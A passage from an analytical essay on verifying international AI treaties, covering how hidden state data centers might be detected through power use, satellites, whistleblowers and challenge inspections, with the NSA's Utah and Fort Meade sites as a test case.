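Electricity use has a similar limit as a way to find hidden data centers. A data center draws steady power day and night, which most commercial buildings don't, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, and some have capacities of up to 500 megawatts. A secret cluster as large as the Utah Data Center could be mistaken for one of the smaller mines. Scher and colleagues are more confident in this method because inspectors could visit every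 site with a suspicious load, including aluminum smelters.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, if a government hides its facilities, inspectors can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They acknowledge that their 10,000 figure for undisguised sites comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

Governments could also put data centers on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that one large enough to train leading models could perhaps stay completely hidden once it was running. Satellites would more likely detect it before then, by watching fabrication yards and cable-laying ships, or during maintenance. The paper considers building on the seabed a much harder way to evade a treaty than the alternatives.

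NSA has never had to hide its buildings to keep its computing capacity secret. Anyone can see the Utah Data Center in overhead images, and its official power rating is public, but the images can't show whether the racks contain H100s, disks or codebreaking chips. The high case for owned machines is ten times the low case, and the two buildings would look the same from outside in both.

### Informants and inspections

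*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements. Interception devices and sensors work only on machines that inspectors can reach, so finding an undeclared cluster depends mostly on people.

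Whistleblowers are hard to recruit in an intelligence agency. Baker and colleagues note that their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. An agency selects its staff for discretion and can have them prosecuted for talking. Scher and colleagues reply that even a carefully compartmentalized project needs many people, some of whom would be alarmed by a secret attempt to build superintelligence. That might well be true of a secret project to train a very powerful model, but an employee whose cluster summarizes intercepted phone calls has much less reason to be alarmed, even if the cluster violates the treaty.

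Edward Snowden revealed far more than any inspection has, but the documents he leaked don't include a total for the NSA's computing power. A leak can prove that a violation happened without providing the figures needed to set a baseline.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a strict schedule for registering clusters. Those above 10,000 H100-equivalents come under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth, and those above 100 by the hundredth. The smallest covered clusters take two years. After that, foreign verification would mainly involve looking for secret state projects. The treaty would rely on national intelligence agencies for this work, and they have an incentive to expose a rival's secret cluster but not to report their own.

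Any country could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, under a rule modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers "any facility or location" in a member state. According to the commentary on the draft, governments may be unable to gather intelligence on work inside a rival's military facilities. The NSA's two largest known sites are on military bases, so an American refusal to allow inspections there would be the first serious test of the rule.

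NSA would have good reason to object, because an inspector looking for GPUs would also see its codebreaking machines. A rival could use the number and type of those machines to judge which of its own messages were at risk. The agency could move its AI chips to a separate building and open only that one, but then the inspector would have to trust that the closed codebreaking hall contained no GPUs. NSA might have a legitimate reason to keep some there, since GPUs can do codebreaking work.

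A power meter on the supply to the closed hall would partly solve this by limiting the estimate of how much computing the hall could be running, though it wouldn't identify the machines. By the formula used for Utah and Fort Meade, a hall drawing 10 megawatts can run at most about 7,000 H100s, or Blackwell chips equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. The agency would have to reveal the hall's electricity use, but this is less of a concession because it has already published how much power each of the two sites can supply to its computers.
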